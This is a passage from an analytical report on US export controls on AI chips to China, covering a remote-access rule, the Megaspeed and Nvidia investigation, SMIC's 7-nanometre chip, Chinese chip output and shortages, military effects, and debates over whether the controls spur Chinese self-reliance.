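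This rule will be harder to enforce than the original chip controls, because a data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its customers. It may also need to know what they are running, because BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops. A Chinese company could rent chips for a recommender and then use them to train something else.

There is some doubt about BIS's part in the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

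### Megaspeed and Nvidia

The rule came out a few days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips. US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026.

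When it listed Megaspeed, BIS cited a "significant risk" that the company and six others were or would become involved in diversion, ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reported. The listing doesn't prove that Megaspeed smuggled anything. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation, and Megaspeed says it did "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

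According to ChinaTechNews, one of the other six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary. BIS has therefore taken a small step towards the tighter listing of Alibaba that Sayers and Montgomery wanted in 2023.

At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He thought this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips, and said the people involved were "not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Nvidia now has software to help locate its chips, but Huang conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it.

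Jensen Huang's account of Megaspeed changed in two days. On 1 December he told House committees in writing that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. His Senate statement said only that he had not believed it was doing so. Hanson (2026) pointed out the difference in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*. The Senate statement could be true even if investigators find that Megaspeed did divert chips.

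Huang's testimony is good evidence that Nvidia no longer disputes the smuggling, but it offers little evidence of how much was smuggled or who was responsible. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed, and when, may become clearer if the Commerce Department releases its letters to the company. A Republican senator has demanded their release, according to Gioino (2026) in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*.

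## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI and military modernization?

The controls have probably slowed China's production of AI chips a great deal and its development of AI models much less. There isn't enough public evidence to determine how they have affected its weapons programmes. Sayers has made no known public judgement on whether the controls work, but Nakashima and Whalen quoted him in October 2022 as saying that Washington's aim was "to degrade their ability to try to catch up with us".

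### Sayers's defence essays

Sayers co-wrote two essays for Defense One that deal directly with China's military. *Countering China's Military Challenge, Today* (2021), written with the former Pentagon official Abraham Denmark, argues that US planners were focusing too much on the Chinese military of 2035 and too little on that of 2025. China had invested heavily in precision missiles that could hit the few large bases that US forces in the region depend on. Sayers and Denmark wanted to spread those forces across more airfields and islands, defend Guam with a land-based missile system, and give every service weapons that can strike ships and land targets. They thought American dominance was no longer realistic and that the US should aim instead to deny Beijing its objectives.

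The second essay, *Send More Aid to Taiwan, Before It's Too Late*, appeared in Defense One in 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In it, Sayers and Dustin Walker, also of AEI, asked Congress for a long-term programme of military grants and loans to Taiwan, starting with at least $1 billion.

Both essays discuss how American and Taiwanese forces could deter an attack. Neither mentions chips, AI or export controls, so they don't show whether Sayers expected technology controls to help.

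### What "slowed" means

China's chips have improved since 2022, but the controls may still have slowed that progress. To find out, analysts would have to compare it with the progress China would have made without the controls. They can't measure that, so they tend to look at how the gap between China and the leading chipmakers has changed.

In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Chris McGuire (2025) says that China was two generations behind the leaders in manufacturing processors in 2019 and three behind by late 2025. In 2019 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was starting to make 14-nanometre chips while the leaders were at 7. Six years later SMIC had reached 7 and the leaders were moving to 2. For chips that China can make in whatever quantity it needs, he puts the gap at five generations. McGuire worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department,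 so he is partly judging his own work, but the count of generations is easy to check.

A wider gap is only indirect evidence that the controls worked, since SMIC might have fallen behind without them. The October 2022 controls also can't explain the whole gap, because Washington had already persuaded the Dutch to withhold extreme ultraviolet machines and had put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020. McGuire thinks the lack of those machines is a main reason China has struggled to get past 7 nanometres.

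Evidence from individual companies is mixed. Fujian Jinhua, a memory chipmaker, nearly went out of business after Washington cut it off from American equipment in 2018. Huawei lost access to US technology in 2019 but recovered with a great deal of state help.

### SMIC's 7-nanometre chip

In August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone. The research firm TechInsights took it apart and concluded that SMIC had made its processor, the Kirin 9000s, according to CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip*. SMIC had used a 7-nanometre process, two generations beyond the 14-nanometre threshold in the October 2022 controls. Chinese state media said the phone showed that American sanctions had failed.

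RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, thought SMIC might have used older deep ultraviolet machines, which would have meant printing some layers in several offset passes. In one pass, the best of these machines can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometres apart. A 7-nanometre process (a label, not a measurement) needs some lines only about 40 nanometres apart, so the factory prints every second line, then shifts the pattern by 40 nanometres and prints the lines in between. Finer layers may need more steps. An extreme ultraviolet machine uses light of a much shorter wavelength and can print lines 40 nanometres apart in one pass.

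Each extra pass takes machine time and creates another chance of misalignment. If every pass ruined 1 percent of the chips, ten passes would ruin about a tenth of them and forty would ruin about a third. A company can accept such losses for an expensive phone, but they are a bigger problem for AI processors, which are much larger and so more likely to contain a defect.

The phone therefore showed that SMIC could make the chip, but not that it could make many of them cheaply. Raimondo said in September 2023 that there was "no evidence" of production at scale. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, called SMIC's process "low-yield", the South China Morning Post reported. Both officials had an interest in playing down the chip. Asked whether SMIC had broken US rules to make it, Estevez said "potentially, yes". If it did, the phone is partly evidence of weak enforcement.

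### How many AI chips China can make

Estimates of chip output are better evidence than the phone. In June 2026 David Feith, a former US official, gave the Senate Banking Committee estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. By these estimates, the United States would produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1 to 2 percent of the American total (Feith 2026). The Huawei figure understates China's output because it leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors, but they would have to produce far more than Huawei to narrow the gap much.

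Chinese chips are also weaker. In November 2025 McGuire estimated that the best Chinese AI chip had 20 percent of the processing power of the best American one, and he expected this to fall to 4 percent, a ratio of 25 to 1, by the end of 2027. Feith said Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. These estimates aren't independent, since Feith cites an article by McGuire for his numbers, and they presumably differ because they compare different chips. Both forecasts rely on what Nvidia and Huawei say they will build.

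Huawei's chips compare better with older Nvidia chips. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But the H100 came out in 2022, and Feith said that even Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR lagged behind it in mid-2026.

Huawei also relied on foreign-made silicon for some of its chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says that Huawei reportedly used shell companies to trick TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, into producing 2 million pieces of silicon for its AI processors. Each 910C contains two, so that was enough for up to a million chips. This is some of the best evidence that the controls have had an effect, because Huawei would hardly have deceived TSMC if SMIC could have made equally good chips in the same numbers.

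China's output may grow quickly from this low base. McGuire says China bought 90 of ASML's immersion lithography machines in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. An undated opinion piece in the Washington Examiner cites reports that China could triple its production of advanced chips in 2026, which would still leave it far behind Nvidia.

### Shortages and the gap in models

Chinese AI companies say they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder called the chip controls his company's biggest constraint, according to *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), a Wall Street Journal letter defending the controls. FDD wrote in December 2025 that DeepSeek and other large Chinese developers were struggling to improve their models because they lacked advanced chips, and had turned to complex and costly workarounds. Feith also named Alibaba and Tencent.

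These complaints of shortages fit the production estimates. A company might exaggerate a shortage to win subsidies or excuse a late product, but it also has reason to play one down to reassure customers and investors. The shortages of 2026 are harder to blame on Washington alone, because Beijing was itself holding up imports of the H200.

The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, roughly matched the advanced American models of the time, and CSIS treated it as a sign that Chinese companies could get by with fewer resources. In late 2026, the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, but they are some months behind the best American models. The leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

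China has stayed close to the United States in AI despite its chip shortage partly because it still has many American chips. DeepSeek said it trained the base model for R1 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the October 2023 revision of the controls. Smuggled and rented chips have added to the supply. Better training methods also get more out of each chip, and companies can learn from what their rivals publish.

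Building one good model takes only a small part of a country's computing power, so a shortage is likely to first limit how many experiments researchers can run and how many customers a company can serve. The best Chinese model could stay close to the American frontier for some time while the rest of China's AI industry fell further behind. A gap of some months between the best Chinese and American models therefore doesn't show that the controls have failed, though it suggests that they haven't yet kept China from building very capable AI.

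### Military effects

US officials told Nakashima and Whalen that advanced computing could help a country develop nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and missile defences. Procurement records suggest that the Chinese military wants advanced chips. In June 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that American companies had designed most of the AI chips ordered in the thousands of Chinese military purchasing records it studied. In January 2024 Reuters, citing Chinese tender documents, reported that military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips since the controls began.

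Those purchases show that the controls had gaps, but not how many purchases the controls prevented or whether they delayed any weapons.

The controls could slow commercial AI without slowing weapons programmes, because many weapons need little computing power by today's standards. The United States designed nearly all the warheads in its present arsenal by the early 1990s, on computers far weaker than a single A100. A few dozen smuggled chips would make little difference to Alibaba but could be very useful to a weapons laboratory. China's government can also give the military priority for scarce chips, so that commercial companies bear most of the shortage.

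Many of the chips in missiles and radars are older types that China makes in large numbers. McGuire says China produced 34 percent of the world's chips at 28 nanometres or older in 2023, and cites a projection of 47 percent by 2027. The missiles that worried Sayers and Denmark in 2021 were in service before the October 2022 controls.

The controls could matter more for military systems that depend on large AI models, such as drones that choose their own targets or tools that sort through intelligence, because these might suffer if Chinese AI companies fell behind. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, places the danger of looser controls mainly in the long term, warning that Washington may be giving up technological advantage for short-term stability with Beijing. But a military can use any model it can download, and the best downloadable models are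 currently only some months behind the leading ones.

### Delay and self-reliance

Overall, McGuire judges that the controls on chipmaking equipment are working, "but not well enough", because allies still sell and service machines that American companies can't. Charles Wessner, an adviser at CSIS, is more sceptical. In *The Limits of Chip Export Controls*, he and two co-authors accept that the controls briefly set China back, raising some chip prices and forcing companies to cut staff. But they argue that the controls also provoked an all-out drive for self-sufficiency, which could eventually leave American chipmakers with stronger rivals.

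Some of their evidence is stronger than the rest. Huawei's Pura 70 phones, with 33 Chinese components and only five foreign ones, show a company replacing its suppliers. A transistor that researchers at Peking University say is faster than TSMC's is much weaker evidence, because a laboratory device may take many years to reach a factory, if it ever does. The memory chipmaker CXMT grew from almost nothing to 5 percent of the world market in five years. But McGuire points out that CXMT was not on the Entity List, so its growth may be better evidence of what a Chinese company can do with foreign equipment than without it.

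Defenders reply that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls. FDD (2025) dates the drive to 2014, when China set up a national fund for its chip industry, and notes that American controls on semiconductors only began to take shape after 2019. That timeline is a good answer to the claim that the controls caused the drive, but a weaker one to Daniel Castro's argument, in Tech Policy Press in June 2026, that they convinced Chinese companies self-sufficiency was "no longer optional". Castro's point is close to ITIF's case for the H200 sales: a state fund can pay for a chip factory but can't supply willing customers.

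China is furthest from self-reliance in chipmaking equipment. McGuire says Chinese toolmakers had 14 percent of their home market in 2023, and that a factory using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90-nanometre chips, a generation that first went on sale in 2004. Wessner and his co-authors would say that China doesn't need to match the best Western technology, only to make products that are nearly as good. That seems plausible for phones but less convincing for AI chips, given how far Huawei's output falls short of what Chinese companies want.

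The critics also worry about losing sales that pay for American research. This has so far been less of a problem for toolmakers than one might expect, since the three largest in the United States sold more than $20 billion of equipment to China in 2024. McGuire regards those sales as a loophole and would stop many of them, so the objection applies more strongly to the rules he wants than to the current ones.

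In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) draw on the history of CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. They argue that such systems tend to grow, which makes them harder to enforce and tempts members to defect. They also argue that CoCom never kept the Soviet Union from key technologies. In one famous case, companies in Japan and Norway sold the Soviets equipment for machining quieter submarine propellers. The chip controls have grown since 2022. Wessner and his co-authors think the Cold War controls largely succeeded, but they too expect a harder task with China, which trades far more with the West and is much better at innovation than the Soviet Union was.

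FDD argues that controls can be powerful without being perfect. The Wall Street Journal letter likewise calls them a "strategic speed bump" and says nobody intended them to be a brick wall. This view is closer to the critics' position than it sounds. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) agrees that controls can delay China but says they can't secure lasting American leadership.

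Much of the disagreement is therefore about how valuable a delay is. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a view among strategic planners that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, would gain an advantage lasting generations. If they are right and such AI is close, holding China back for even two or three years could be worth almost any loss of sales. But if the competition lasts for decades, a stronger and more independent Chinese chip industry is a much more serious drawback of the controls. Wessner would keep targeted restrictions either way, but wants Washington to use the extra time to invest in American research and manufacturing.
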